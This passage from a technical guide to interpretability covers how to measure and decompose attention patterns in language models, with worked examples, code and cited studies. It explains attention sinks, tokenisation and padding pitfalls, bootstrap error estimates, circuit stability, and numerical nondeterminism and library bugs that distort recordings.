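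Queries and keys depend linearly on the residual stream, so you can split a pre-softmax attention score into a sum of terms, one for each pairing of a feature at the reading token with a feature at the token it reads. Suppose one feature is active at the reading token with strength 2, and two are active at the other token with strengths 3 and 1. If the head's matrices give these pairs interactions of 0.5 and −1, the terms are 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3 and 2 × 1 × (−1) = −2, so the score is 1. A real model's score also includes terms for biases and for the part of the residual stream that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct.

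To find out which heads to examine, Kamath and colleagues calculated how much each head contributes to the influence of one feature on another in the next layer. They then tested their explanations by strengthening or weakening features:

- **Repeating a name.** In a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends in "Aunt", the relevant heads looked both for names in general and for names of aunts and uncles. Suppressing the second kind of feature at "Sally", only where these heads compute their keys, made the model predict common aunt names instead.
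- **Opposites.** Asked in French for the opposite of "petit" (small), the model answers "grand". Suppressing "opposite" features at the reading token made it suggest synonyms of "petit".
- **Checking a statement.** When asked whether a banana is yellow, some heads attend from the colour to "banana" if the two fit, and others if they don't. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one changed where both groups attended, and the answer went from yes to no.

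In the last example, Kamath and colleagues expected the model to work out a banana's colour first and then compare it with the colour in the question, but they found no clear evidence of this. The heads seemed to check directly whether the colour in the question fit the banana, and the same heads responded to correct and incorrect sums.

The method explains attention scores, but after the softmax, a token's weight also depends on the other tokens' scores. A token can get a large weight because all the others have low scores, and finding the features responsible still takes manual inspection. In some cases, the unexplained part of the residual stream hid the next step. The analysis also left out position, which probably matters when several earlier names would fit.

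Franco and colleagues deal with the competition directly in their 2026 method, ACC++. It uses the model's own weights instead of a trained autoencoder, and needs one forward pass per prompt:

1. Choose a head and a pair of tokens with a large weight between them.
2. Split the residual stream into the outputs of all earlier heads and MLPs, plus the embedding.
3. Split each of these outputs further along the directions that the head's query and key matrices respond to. Each piece is a candidate signal.
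4. Estimate how much each signal contributes to the weight after the softmax, and remove the strongest ones until the weight falls below a threshold.
5. Repeat this for the earlier heads that sent the signals.

This method produces much smaller circuits than the group's previous one, which approximated the softmax. For the task with two names, the average number of connections fell from 639 to 154 in GPT-2 small and from 7,086 to 215 in Gemma 2 2B.

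Heads in GPT-2 receive different information depending on the order of the names (Section 5). In the circuits for name mover head 9.9, if the right name comes second in the sentence, four earlier heads mark it with a signal that was automatically labelled "second item in a parallel pair". If the right name comes first, this signal can't identify it, and head 9.9 relies on more general cues about sentence structure. Averaging over both kinds of sentence would hide the difference between the two mechanisms.

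Removing these signals always lowers the attention weight, because ACC++ selects them for that effect, but you need a separate test to see whether they affect the answer. When Franco and colleagues removed groups of signals in the two-name task, the model's performance often changed. The threshold in step 4 is based on a rule of thumb, and the method doesn't trace what caused an MLP to send a signal. The tracing also starts from components that directly affect the logits in a normal run, so it can miss a backup head that becomes active only after you remove another head.

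## Errors from tokens, padding and the choice of prompts

Even an exact recording gives a misleading score if the model received the wrong tokens or the prompts were a poor sample of the texts you care about. The first token usually distorts scores the most.

### Attention sinks

In most trained language models, many heads put most of their weight on the first token regardless of the text. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, found that weight on the BOS token averaged at least 0.8 over 170 prompts in 46% of the heads in Llama 3.1 8B, 73% in the 70B model and 78% in the 405B model.

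One explanation is that the softmax makes the weights in a row sum to one, so a head can't attend to nothing. If no token is relevant, the head can keep its output small by attending to a token with a short value vector. Barbero and colleagues show a first-layer head in Gemma 7B that works this way. It attends sharply when the previous token is an apostrophe and otherwise attends to the BOS token, which has the shortest value vector in the prompt.

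*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) proves a version of this for a task in which the model must output the average of the earlier tokens when it reaches a trigger, and zero at every other position. A one-layer softmax model can bring its error close to zero only by putting nearly all its attention weight on a fixed token wherever there is no trigger. For deeper models, the theorem guarantees only that at least one layer has a sink at some position. ReLU attention, whose weights can all be zero, solved the task without a sink.

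A second explanation is that idle heads, which attend mostly to the first token, are useful because they slow the mixing of information between tokens. Every layer does some of this mixing, and in a deep model with a long text it can make the vectors at different positions too similar. Barbero and colleagues changed "greatest" to "best" in a prompt for Gemma 7B, and the change spread much further through the other tokens' vectors when the prompt had no BOS token. Removing that token also gives Gemma an unusual input, so this test doesn't isolate the effect of the sink. Their training experiments are stronger evidence. Models of about 120 million parameters formed almost no sinks when trained on texts of 128 tokens, and many more when trained on longer ones.

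The two explanations are compatible, since the first concerns how a softmax head can do nothing and the second concerns why a model benefits from heads that do nothing. Other work describes how the sink arises inside the network. According to *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026), a few early MLPs give certain tokens extremely large values in the residual stream. After normalisation, these tokens have nearly the same vector in every prompt, so their keys hardly change, and heads whose queries match those keys attend to them. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink*, trace the cause further back, to the averaging of values. The first token can attend only to itself, so its value is never averaged with others and varies more than the averages at later positions. By changing the mask or amplifying the variance of a chosen token, they produced sinks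 at any position they chose, so a sink can be in a column other than the first.

Gated attention gives heads another way to do nothing. A gate multiplies each number in a head's output by a factor between 0 and 1, which it computes from the residual stream at the reading token. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, found that gating cut the average attention weight on the first token from 46.7% to 4.8%, and in one layer from 83% to 4%. The result fits both explanations, because a closed gate also stops mixing.

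Rizwan, Salam and Uddin (2026), in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, did not see this drop when they trained models of about a million parameters, which may be too small to show it. They also note that the developers of Kimi K3, a large model with gates in its softmax layers, published benchmark scores but no sink measurements. Measuring the first column is safer than inferring it from the architecture. Analysing a gated model also requires recording the gate, because a weight of 0.75 with a gate of 0.02 contributes only as much as an ungated weight of 0.015.

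### Scoring with and without the first token

Suppose a head puts 0.92 of its weight on the first token, 0.06 on the token you expect it to attend to, and 0.02 on the rest. The head's raw score is 0.06. If you drop the first token and rescale the row to sum to one, the score becomes 0.06 / 0.08 = 0.75.

The raw score measures how much of the head's total weight goes to the target. The renormalised score measures how the head divides the weight it doesn't put on the first token. The renormalised score is often more useful, because a large weight on a token with a short value vector adds little to the head's output (see section 6).

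Renormalising misleads when there is hardly any weight left to divide. A row with 0.9992 on the first token, 0.0006 on the target and 0.0002 elsewhere also gets 0.75, although it moves a hundredth as much from the target. Such rows can also dominate an average:

| Row | First token | Target | Renormalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active | 0.10 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Resting | 0.99 | 0.001 | 0.10 |

The mean of the two renormalised scores is 0.50. Adding up the target weights and dividing by all the weight outside the first column gives 0.811 / 0.91 = 0.89, which counts each row by how active the head was. This function returns what you need for either version, along with the sink weight:

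```python
def split_sink(A):
    rest = A[..., 1:, 1:]                    # drop first row and column
    return rest, rest.sum(dim=-1), A[..., 1:, 0]
```

It also drops the first row, which can't be rescaled (see section 2). Positions in `rest` are one lower than in the original pattern.

If the first token is a real word, dropping its column also removes any genuine attention to that word. In models that work with a BOS token, adding one at the start gives the sink its own column. Dropping the first column does not remove sinks in other columns. The agent that Haklay and colleagues built for studying heads receives only renormalised patterns without the BOS column, so it can tell where a head's remaining weight goes but not whether the head was active. Publishing the raw score, the renormalised score and the average sink weight together avoids this problem.

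### Errors in the input

Deleting the BOS column after a run is very different from leaving the token out of the prompt. Barbero and colleagues tested the second on their small models, and the damage depended on how they had trained them:

| BOS token in training | Heads with a sink, with and without BOS in the prompt | Loss, with and without |
|---|---|---|
| Always first | 91% and 0.05% | 2.69 and 7.56 |
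| Before each document, attention limited to that document | 83% and 50% | 2.67 and 2.68 |
| Never | 65% and 65% | 2.69 and 2.70 |

Here a head has a sink if its average attention weight on the first token is above 0.3. A missing BOS token ruined the first model's predictions but barely affected those of the other models.

Libraries differ in whether they add a BOS token. TransformerLens puts one in front of strings by default, even for models trained without one, because heads tend to use position 0 as a resting state (*transformer_lens.model_bridge.bridge module*). GPT-2's own tokenizer adds none, so "The cat sat on the mat" gives a 7 × 7 pattern in TransformerLens and a 6 × 6 pattern in the Transformers library. The `generate` function in TransformerLens accepts the `prepend_bos` setting but ignores it, so a string can have a BOS token when you record its attention patterns and none when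 you generate a continuation. If you tokenize only a fragment of a prompt to find a word's position, the position will be one too high unless you set `prepend_bos=False`. Passing token IDs instead of strings, as in section 2, prevents these mismatches.

**Chat templates.** A chat model expects special markers around each turn. Without them, you record how the model processes a plain document, which may not be how it behaves in a conversation. Many templates include a BOS token, so if you format the conversation as text and then tokenize it, the tokenizer may add a second one. Setting `add_special_tokens=False` when tokenizing prevents this. Leaving out `add_generation_prompt=True` usually omits the marker that opens the model's reply, so the last row of the attention matrix belongs to the end of the user's turn. Some templates also insert a system message or the current date, and the date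 can change the tokens for the same question from one day to the next.

For many tokenizers, "hello", " hello" and "Hello" are three different tokens. A name at the start of a text may therefore be tokenized differently from the same name later, and a head that matches exact tokens will not connect them. Joining two pieces of text can also change the tokens at the boundary. If a prompt ends in a space, that space is often a separate token, although the model normally predicts the space and the next word together.

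**Padding.** Prompts in a batch must have the same length, so the tokenizer fills up the shorter ones. With padding on the right, the causal mask already protects the real tokens, but the last row of a short prompt belongs to padding. With padding on the left, the last row is correct, but the model needs a mask to hide the padding and position numbers that start at the first real word. For GPT-2, a plain forward pass counts positions from the left edge unless you supply them:

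```python
tok.pad_token, tok.padding_side = tok.eos_token, "left"
batch = tok(prompts, return_tensors="pt", padding=True)
mask = batch["attention_mask"]
pos = (mask.cumsum(dim=-1) - 1).clamp(min=0)
with torch.no_grad():
    out = model(**batch, position_ids=pos, output_attentions=True)
```

GPT-2 adds a learned vector for each position, so wrong position numbers change its computation. In models that rotate queries and keys, shifting all positions equally has almost no effect, because attention scores depend only on the distances between tokens. GPT-2 also uses the same token for padding and BOS, so a custom mask that hides every token with the padding ID also hides the real BOS token, which acts as the attention sink.

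Left padding also moves the attention sink to a later column. If a head puts 0.6 of its attention on the first real token of each of two prompts, but only one prompt has padding in front, averaging column 0 across them gives 0.3. Running prompts of equal length together, or one prompt at a time, avoids these padding errors.

With `truncation=True`, the tokenizer cuts long texts without raising an error. It usually cuts the end, where a question about a document often appears. In an induction test, a BOS token and two copies of a 600-token block make 1,201 tokens. GPT-2 accepts only 1,024, so the second copy loses its last 177. If the code then takes half the remaining length as the block length, every induction target is wrong. TransformerLens lets you raise the limit with `n_ctx`, but shows a warning that quality may fall beyond the length a model was trained on.

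The pattern often gives the error away:

| Error | What to look for |
|---|---|
| Missing BOS token | The first word becomes the sink, or the first column fades and the pattern looks blurred |
| Doubled BOS token | One row and column too many, with the sink sometimes spread over two columns |
| Missing chat template | No columns for turn markers, and a last row that belongs to an ordinary word |
| Changed spaces | Gaps in the induction or duplicate-token stripe |
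| Left padding without a mask | Weight in columns before the text begins |
| Right padding | Extra rows at the bottom |
| Wrong position numbers | A blurred previous-token line in models with learned positions |
| Truncation | A matrix whose size is exactly the limit |

Printing every token with its number, in quotation marks so that spaces are visible, catches most of these errors before the run.

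### Sampling error

A head score is an average over a sample of prompts, and a different sample would have given a different average. If the scores of m prompts have a standard deviation s, the standard error of their mean is s / √m. With 25 prompts and a standard deviation of 0.15, the standard error is 0.03, so a 95% interval extends about 0.06 on each side of the mean. Halving the interval takes four times as many prompts.

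The rows of a prompt share its topic, length and wording, so they are not independent. Treating 25 prompts of 100 rows as 2,500 separate observations can make the standard error up to ten times too small. For the same reason, if you want to generalise to other wordings, a thousand prompts built from ten templates may contain little more information than ten prompts, so it is better to resample whole templates.

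A bootstrap estimates the error by drawing prompts with replacement and recomputing the scores each time. It needs one score per prompt and head, which the `stripe` function from section 5 returns if you average over `dim=-1` only:

```python
def bootstrap(scores, draws=2000):           # prompts × heads
    m = scores.shape[0]
    pick = torch.randint(m, (draws, m))
    return scores[pick].mean(dim=1)          # draws × heads

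means = bootstrap(scores)
low, high = means.quantile(torch.tensor([0.025, 0.975]), dim=0)
```

Each draw uses the same prompts for all heads, so you can compare two heads by subtracting their columns in `means` and looking at the spread of the difference. This spread is often much narrower than the two separate intervals suggest, because a difficult prompt tends to lower both scores.

### Picking the best of many heads

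Suppose all 144 heads of GPT-2 have the same true score and their measured scores differ only by independent, normally distributed errors. The highest measured score will on average be about 2.6 standard errors too high, or 0.08 if the standard error is 0.03. With 1,024 heads, it will be about 3.2 standard errors too high. In practice true scores differ and errors are correlated, so the bias is usually smaller. The bias hardly matters for GPT-2's five induction heads, which score far above the rest, but it can determine which heads score just above a threshold.

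Choosing heads on one set of prompts and reporting their scores on a fresh set removes this bias. The same applies to anything else you tuned on the first set, such as the threshold or the layer range. A bootstrap on the prompts used to choose the heads doesn't remove the bias, because its intervals are centred on the inflated score.

Fresh prompts don't tell you what score a head would get without having learned anything. A model with the same architecture and random weights does:

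```python
control = AutoModelForCausalLM.from_config(
    model.config, attn_implementation="eager").eval()
```

TransformerLens can also build small random models, with `boot_native`. At the start of training, attention is usually close to even, so row i puts a weight of about 1/i on each token. The previous-token score is then about 0.21 on prompts of 10 tokens and 0.04 on prompts of 100. Comparing the best trained head with the best random one allows for the effect of selecting the highest score from many heads.

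However, a random model has no sinks, so a trained head that attends to a sink most of the time can score below the random model even if it has learned the behaviour. Comparison with a random model also can't show whether a head responds to the content of the text. For induction, a useful second control is a sequence of the same length in which nothing repeats. A head that always attends n − 1 tokens back scores well on both sequences, while an induction head scores well only on the one with a repetition.

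### How much circuits change with the prompts

Most published measurements of this kind of variation concern circuits. Automated circuit discovery scores each connection between components by its effect on a task and keeps the strongest. Researchers then compare the connections in two circuits by their Jaccard similarity (see section 5).

In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) repeated the search on 100 bootstrap samples of the prompts. They used GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B, with three tasks: the two-name task from section 6, matching a verb to its noun, and completing a span of years. Across models and tasks, the average similarity was 0.56 between circuits from the bootstrap samples, 0.79 between circuits from newly generated datasets, and 0.80 between circuits from paraphrased prompts.

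The bootstrap had the lowest similarity, which is odd because two bootstrap samples should differ about as much as two fresh samples of the same size. Other differences between the conditions probably contributed, such as the paraphrasing test leaving out the verb task. Many circuits were also tiny. In the instruction-tuned Llama, they had between 3 and 33 connections, depending on the method and task, and two circuits of seven connections that share six have a similarity of only 0.75. This model's circuits for the two-name task disagreed with the full model on at least 69% of prompts, so they were poor explanations to begin with.

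Méloux and colleagues also measured exact effects on single prompts in GPT-2 small. For a typical connection, the standard deviation across prompts was about half the mean. With the usual gradient-based approximation, it often exceeded the mean. If the standard deviation equals the mean, averaging over 100 prompts gives a standard error of 10% of the mean. That is accurate enough for strong connections, but many weak ones are so close to the cutoff that a small error can change whether they are included. Méloux and colleagues tentatively propose calling a circuit stable only if its similarity is at least 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap samples.

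Part of the variation comes from the scoring method. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) compared two scoring methods on four GPT-2 and Pythia models, using four samples of 1,000 prompts drawn from about 10,000. Both methods move the input in steps from an altered prompt to the original and record the gradient at each step. The established method multiplies the average gradient by the total change in the activation, while the new one multiplies each gradient by the change in its own step and adds the results. If an activation goes from 0 to 3 to 4 and the gradients are 1 and 5, the established method gives 3 × 4 = 12 and the new one gives 1 × 3 + 5 × 1 = 8. The new method's circuits overlapped across samples at least as much as the established method's, and often more, and reproduced the model's behaviour about equally well.

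Better scoring did not remove the effect of wording. When Wu and colleagues traced a circuit for each prompt of the verb task in GPT-2 small, the templates fell into two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group but almost not at all between groups. Franco and colleagues found similar clusters with another method, using two name orders and 15 wordings. This is consistent with the high similarity for paraphrases in the earlier study, which compared circuits averaged over whole datasets, because averaging can hide differences between prompts. Wu and colleagues conclude that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable because there are countless ways to phrase a task. At the least, a circuit found with one template needs testing on others.

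Two circuits can also look different and do the same job. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for the task of copying a token from an earlier occurrence of the same sequence. The prompts used tokens from one of four frequency bands or a mixture, and the researchers repeated each extraction three times with new tokens. Circuits from the same band were hardly more alike (similarities of 0.39 to 0.80) than circuits from different bands (0.37 to 0.76), so the differences between bands don't show that models handle rare and common tokens differently. Connections found in only one band helped on the other bands 81 to 97% as much as on their own band, and only 1 to 2% of them appeared in all three repeats.

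Many of these unstable connections involved heads that attend mostly to the BOS token or spread their attention widely. The path from previous-token heads to induction heads was almost entirely shared between bands. Every circuit also outperformed 100 random circuits of the same size. As a control, Makou and colleagues trained small models to follow two different rules, and their tests did detect the difference.

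*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports a less reassuring result for GPT-2 small. The circuits it found were more stable than random circuits of the same size (instability of 0.27 versus 0.42), but their functions were practically uncorrelated. The study varied the search objective, the ablation and the metric as well as the prompts. Makou and colleagues kept the method fixed, so the agreement they found may hold only within one method.

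Results become steadily more stable with more examples, as *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) found for image models. Averages are also more stable than lists of circuit components. *CircuitSteer* (2026) drew two sets of examples for Gemma 2 2B and got circuits with similarities of 0.77 for toxic text and 0.58 for sycophancy. The vectors it computed from those circuits to change the model's behaviour were nearly the same, with cosine similarities of 0.90 and 0.97.

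None of these figures applies directly to head scores, which are plain averages and involve no search. But a list of the "top ten heads" has a cutoff too, and you can measure its stability with the bootstrap from above:

```python
top = means.topk(10, dim=1).indices
share = torch.bincount(top.flatten(), minlength=means.shape[1]) / len(means)
```

`share` is the fraction of draws in which each head ranks in the top ten. A head with a share of 0.98 is consistently in the top ten for this kind of prompt, while one with a share of 0.52 is there largely by chance.

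## Why the same weights can give different measurements

Running a model twice on the same token IDs can produce different attention patterns. Most differences come from rounding, and you can estimate their size and allow for them. Others come from software bugs or changed defaults, which can produce a pattern that has little to do with the model's normal computation.

### What one rounding step does

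The 16-bit format bfloat16 stores each number with eight significant bits. Between 16 and 32, it can represent only multiples of 0.125, so an attention score of 20.06 becomes 20 and a score of 20.07 becomes 20.125. Rounding can therefore shift a score in this range by up to 0.0625. Because the softmax exponentiates the scores, an error in one score can change the ratio of two tokens' attention weights by a factor of up to exp(0.0625), or about 6%.

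Suppose a row has two tokens, and the first has a score of exactly 20. If the second has a score of 20.06, bfloat16 rounds it to 20, and each token gets a weight of 0.5. If the second has a score of 20.07, its weight is 0.531. Without rounding, the second token's weight would have been 0.515 in the first case and 0.517 in the second. Rounding enlarges the difference between the two cases. It also creates a tie in the first case, which affects measures that count where the largest weight goes, such as the retrieval score in section 5.

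| Format | Significant bits | Step between 16 and 32 | Largest change in odds from one rounded score |
|---|---|---|---|
| bfloat16 | 8 | 0.125 | 6.4% |
| float16 | 11 | 0.016 | 0.8% |
| float32 | 24 | 0.000002 | 0.0001% |

Float16 is more precise than bfloat16 but can't store numbers above 65,504. In *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, Khatri (2026) ran Gemma 3 4B in float16 and got "not a number" for every logit and for every residual-stream vector he recorded from the middle layer onwards.

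The usual eager code stores the scores in the model's own format, so a bfloat16 model rounds them as in the example. Fused kernels normally keep the scores in 32 bits until after the softmax. The two methods can therefore give different attention weights even if they add numbers in the same order.

### Why the order of addition changes

Every score, softmax total and entry in a matrix product is a sum of many numbers. A computer rounds as it adds, so the order of addition can change the result. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in bfloat16, where the next number after 1 is about 1.0078. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, which is enough to round the total up to 1.0078. If they are added to 1 one at a time, the total stays at 1 because each is too small to round it up.

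GPU kernels usually keep their running totals in 32 bits and round to 16 bits only when they store the result. Changing the order of the additions changes the 32-bit total very slightly. The two totals usually round to the same 16-bit number, but if they are on opposite sides of a rounding boundary, the stored numbers differ by a whole 16-bit step. A layer stores thousands of numbers per token, so a few of them usually differ.

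Yuan and colleagues attribute the varying order to how the GPU schedules parallel threads. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) quotes this explanation and rejects it. The order in which threads finish affects a sum only if each thread adds its part to the total as soon as it is ready, and a typical forward pass contains no such operation. The lab multiplied the same two bfloat16 matrices 1,000 times on a GPU and got exactly the same result each time.

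According to the lab, the main cause is that kernels divide up sums differently depending on the batch size. With many rows, each GPU core can add up a whole row. With only a few, most cores would be idle, so the kernel splits each sum among several cores and then combines the parts. The result for the first row of a batch can therefore change with the number of other rows, but not with their content. A kernel that avoids this is called batch-invariant. Matrix multiplication, normalisation and attention all need special kernels to achieve this.

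In a serving engine, attention also depends on how much of a prompt the engine has already processed. Suppose a kernel works through the keys in blocks of 32, and a prompt has 128 tokens. If it processes the whole prompt at once, it uses four blocks. If 80 tokens are already in the cache and the kernel handles cached and new keys separately, it uses three blocks for the cached keys and two for the 48 new ones. The sums come out slightly differently because the same keys are now in five groups. So a shared prefix or a long prompt split into chunks can change the last digits of a recording.

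The number of GPUs matters for a similar reason. When several GPUs share a layer, each computes part of a sum and the engine then combines the parts. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) calls this dependence on GPU count the last major unsolved source of differences in inference, and presents kernels that add in the same order for any number of GPUs.

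A different type of GPU or a new version of PyTorch can bring different kernels as well. You may not notice the change, because SDPA selects its fastest routine automatically on NVIDIA GPUs. Hugging Face documents a way to fix the choice:

```python
from torch.nn.attention import SDPBackend, sdpa_kernel

with sdpa_kernel(SDPBackend.FLASH_ATTENTION), torch.no_grad():
    out = model(**inputs)
```

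### How large the differences are within one pass

To measure the effect of batch size on the residual stream, Khatri ran the same texts through Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Gemma 3 4B in batches of 4, 8 and 16 and compared the vectors at the last prompt token. In bfloat16, the typical difference between two batch sizes was 1.3% of the vector's length for Llama, 1.0% for Qwen and 0.5% for Gemma. In float16, the difference was about eight times smaller, which matches that format's three extra mantissa bits. In float32, nearly all the vectors from Llama and Qwen were identical to the last bit, and those from Gemma differed by less than one part in a million.

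For Gemma, changing the batch size in bfloat16 moved the vectors slightly more than switching from float32 to bfloat16 did. The vectors from batches of 4 and 16 also differed no more than those from batches of 4 and 8. Each batch size seems to produce its own random set of rounding errors, so using a batch size similar to someone else's doesn't bring your numbers closer to theirs.

In Khatri's data, these errors grew by about 1% per layer. *Numerical Instability and Chaos* (Islam, Villarreal and colleagues, 2026) describes an "avalanche effect" in the early layers, where a tiny disturbance either grows rapidly or disappears completely. Both findings can be right, because Khatri's first measurement comes after block 3, and any avalanche may be over by then.

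Khatri did not record attention patterns, so his percentages don't translate directly into errors in attention weights. His test of how well the vectors keep the same neighbours is closer to the problem of ranking heads. For each text, he listed the ten other texts with the most similar vectors. After he changed the batch size in bfloat16, the overlap between the old and new lists was 0.95. The overall arrangement of the vectors hardly changed, but nearly tied texts swapped places. Heads with nearly equal scores can swap places in the same way.

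Model outputs also vary for similar reasons. *Factorized Context Attention* (2026) ran 225 multiple-choice questions through Qwen3-4B in batches of eight and one at a time, and compared the logits for the possible answers. The typical difference was 0.25, or two bfloat16 steps, and the largest was 1.75. Repeating a run with the same batches gave identical results for all 11 questions checked. *Pretraining Transformers with Quantized Softmax in Attention* (2026) ran the same trained model on two types of GPU with different PyTorch versions. The average loss differed by up to 0.0005 nats, and the loss on a single block of text by up to 0.0125 nats. The paper therefore interprets differences of about 0.001 nats only when both measurements come from the same set-up.

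### When the model writes a different token

Rounding errors within one pass stay small, but they can lead to different text during generation. In greedy decoding, the model always picks the most likely next token. If two candidates are nearly tied, rounding can reverse their order, so two runs pick different tokens and every later step has a different input.

Thinking Machines Lab asked Qwen3-235B 1,000 times to "Tell me about Richard Feynman", with greedy decoding. The answers agreed for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". After 1,000 tokens, there were 80 different answers. With batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 were identical.

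Khatri's data show how often this happens with short continuations. The table gives the share of texts for which two batch sizes led to different tokens:

| Format | At the first generated token | By the 20th |
|---|---|---|
| bfloat16 | 2.1% | 25% |
| float16 | 0.4% | 3.6% |
| float32 | 0% | 0% |

Long answers diverge more. Yuan and colleagues ran models in 12 set-ups that combined two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes. In bfloat16, over 90% of a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model's answers to a set of maths problems diverged at some point, compared with 2.2% in float32. On the harder AIME 2024 test, accuracy in bfloat16 had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the set-ups. That test has only 30 problems, so three changed answers can shift accuracy by 10 points.

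Comparing recordings from generated text mixes the effects of numerical error with those of differences in the text itself. Khatri separated the two with probes, small classifiers that predict a property of the text from the residual stream. He applied the same probe to two runs and compared its classifications at the 20th generated token. They differed in 0.15% of cases where the runs had produced the same tokens, and in 12.9% of cases where the tokens differed. The second figure is a poor measure of numerical error because the probe was applied to different text in each run.

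For attention measurements, the solution is to generate the text once, save its token IDs, and use those IDs in every later run. You can then compute head scores with different kernels or batch sizes on the same tokens. This is particularly important for the retrieval score, which depends on the token the model generates as well as on the attention pattern. If each set-up generates its own answer, a head can lose its score because the model generated a different word.

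### The price of identical results

*Factorized Context Attention* got identical results by running the sequences one at a time, even after a change to its code. This is often enough for research on a single machine, but it doesn't guarantee that results will match elsewhere. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) warns that scheduling, precision settings and the engine version can change the numbers even when the batch shape is fixed.

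The serving engines vLLM and SGLang both have batch-invariant modes. In Thinking Machines Lab's test with Qwen3-8B, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds normally and 42 with batch-invariant kernels. *LLM-42* (2026) found that one request needing exact repeatability forced all the others through the slower kernels, which cut throughput by 56%. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that its own batch-invariant kernels slow inference very little, so the slowdown seems to depend on how much engineering work goes into the kernels. *BlockLock* (2026) uses the ordinary kernels but keeps the batch size and layout constant. The results then don't depend on the content of other requests in the batch, but they still change if you choose another batch size.

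Float32 removes most of the variation without special kernels, but it roughly doubles memory use and running time. Yuan and colleagues propose LayerCast, which stores the weights in 16 bits and converts each to 32 bits just before use. It used 34% less memory than full float32, and fewer than 3.4% of answers diverged.

Batch-invariant kernels make results repeatable but not more accurate, because a bfloat16 model that uses them makes the same rounding errors every time. Thinking Machines Lab notes that results can still differ between types of GPU and versions of PyTorch.

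### Recording can change the result

The tests in section 2 compare logits with and without recording and require an exact match. This works in ordinary PyTorch code, where each operation stores its result before the next one begins. Serving engines often use a compiler that fuses several operations into one kernel and keeps the intermediate results in 32 bits. If you place a hook between two of these operations, the kernel has to stop there and store the intermediate result in the model's 16-bit format.

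Suppose a fused kernel multiplies an intermediate value of 10.03 by 3. The result is 30.09, which bfloat16 stores as 30.125. If a hook is added just to copy the intermediate value, 10.03 is first rounded to 10 in bfloat16, so the result is 30 and the model's output changes.

Yu and colleagues, who developed DMI-Lib, tested whether hooks change the output of Qwen3-0.6B in vLLM. Hooks on the residual stream, values, attention outputs and MLPs left the output bit-for-bit identical. Hooks on the queries and keys changed it in bfloat16 but not in float32. Qwen3 normalises and rotates its queries and keys before the attention kernel reads them, so a compiler could fuse several operations at this point.

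Unfortunately, you need the queries and keys to recompute patterns. The recomputed pattern is still correct for the run with the hooks, but that run can differ slightly from one without them. Capturing the tensors where they enter the attention kernel should disturb the run less, because an unfused attention kernel reads them from memory anyway. If the logits change when you switch on recording, you can use the float32 test from section 3 to determine whether broken fusion or a faulty hook is responsible.

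### Errors in the libraries

A missing causal mask can change the attention patterns that the same weights produce. SDPA can apply the causal mask itself if the calling code sets a flag, so the Llama code in the Transformers library often gave it no mask. When a user requested patterns, the library fell back to eager attention, which has no such flag and needs an explicit mask. Some versions didn't supply one, so every token could attend to later tokens, and both the recorded patterns and the logits were wrong. The fix was to build the full mask whenever a user requests patterns. Loading the model with `attn_implementation="eager"` avoids the fallback.

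This bug may explain a pattern that one user got from Llama 2 for the text "Cats chase dogs". The user expected zeros above the diagonal, but the first of six tokens put only 35% of its weight on itself and the rest on the five tokens after it. Every row summed to one. A missing mask produces this kind of pattern. The user had also requested patterns without choosing a backend or supplying a mask, which are the conditions for the bug. But the user did not give a library version, and older versions did not use SDPA by default, so the bug is a likely but unconfirmed cause.

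**An inverted mask.** Llama 4 had the opposite problem. SemanticDiff's *In Llama4 fix wrongly inverted causal attention mask when using SDPA implementation* explains that the code started with a mask of numbers, in which 0 meant "allowed" and a very large negative number meant "forbidden". It then converted 0 to false and every other number to true. In SDPA, true means "allowed", so the conversion swapped the allowed and forbidden positions. The fix removed the conversion.

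An inverted causal mask lets tokens attend only to later tokens. Eager attention would not have shown this error, because it adds the original numbers to the scores. The recorded patterns would have looked correct while the model's normal runs under SDPA were wrong. Comparing the logits from the two backends, as section 2 recommends, would have revealed the error.

**A changed return type.** Dumas reports that the switch from tuples to tensors in Transformers 4.54 (section 2) caused silent bugs in many interpretability experiments. Old hooks for Llama and Qwen layers use `output[0]` to get the residual stream, which was the first item of the tuple. `output[0]` now returns the residual stream for only the first prompt in the batch, and the code may still run.

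For example, suppose a hook sets `output[0][:, -1] = 0` to erase the vector at the last token of every prompt. With a tuple, that works. With a tensor, the same line erases the last component of every token's vector in the first prompt and leaves all other prompts alone. The logits change in both cases, so it looks as if the experiment has worked. A hook can handle both versions and check the shape:

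```python
def residual(output):
    x = output[0] if isinstance(output, tuple) else output
    assert x.ndim == 3               # batch × tokens × d_model
    return x
```

Attention modules still return a tuple, so hooks that record patterns there did not have this problem.

**Missing outputs.** The missing CLIP patterns mentioned in section 2 were easier to notice because the user got `None`. According to SemanticDiff's *Fix CLIPOutput attentions not being returned*, the encoder inside CLIP returned its patterns, but the text and vision modules around it left them out of their own output. The fix added the missing fields to both modules. In an affected version, a forward hook on the attention modules can still record the patterns.

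Until February 2026, the Transformers library could also mix up recordings when several threads used one model at the same time. The library attached its recording code to the model object, which the threads shared, so an attention pattern from one request could end up in the output of another. Typical symptoms are a wrong number of layers or a pattern whose size doesn't match the prompt, but if all prompts have the same length, the patterns can look normal. Updating the library solves the problem. In older versions, a lock can keep more than one thread from running the model at a time.

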